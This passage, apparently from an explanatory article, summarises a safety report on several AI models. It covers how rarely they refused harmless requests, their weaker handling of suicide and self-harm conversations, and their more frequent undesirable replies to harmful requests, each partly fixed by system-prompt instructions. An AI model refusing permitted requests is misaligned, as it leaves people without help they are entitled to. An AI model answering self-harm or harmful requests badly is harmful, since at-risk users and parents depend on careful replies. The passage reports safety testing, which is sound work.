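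For that kind of question, training and instructions matter more. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, says that the models very rarely refused harmless requests in areas such as user wellbeing, but had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its own chat service gives the model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models. Safety instructions in the system prompt helped again. Other companies' apps built on the same model don't automatically include those instructions, so a parent or a person at risk could get a worse answer there.
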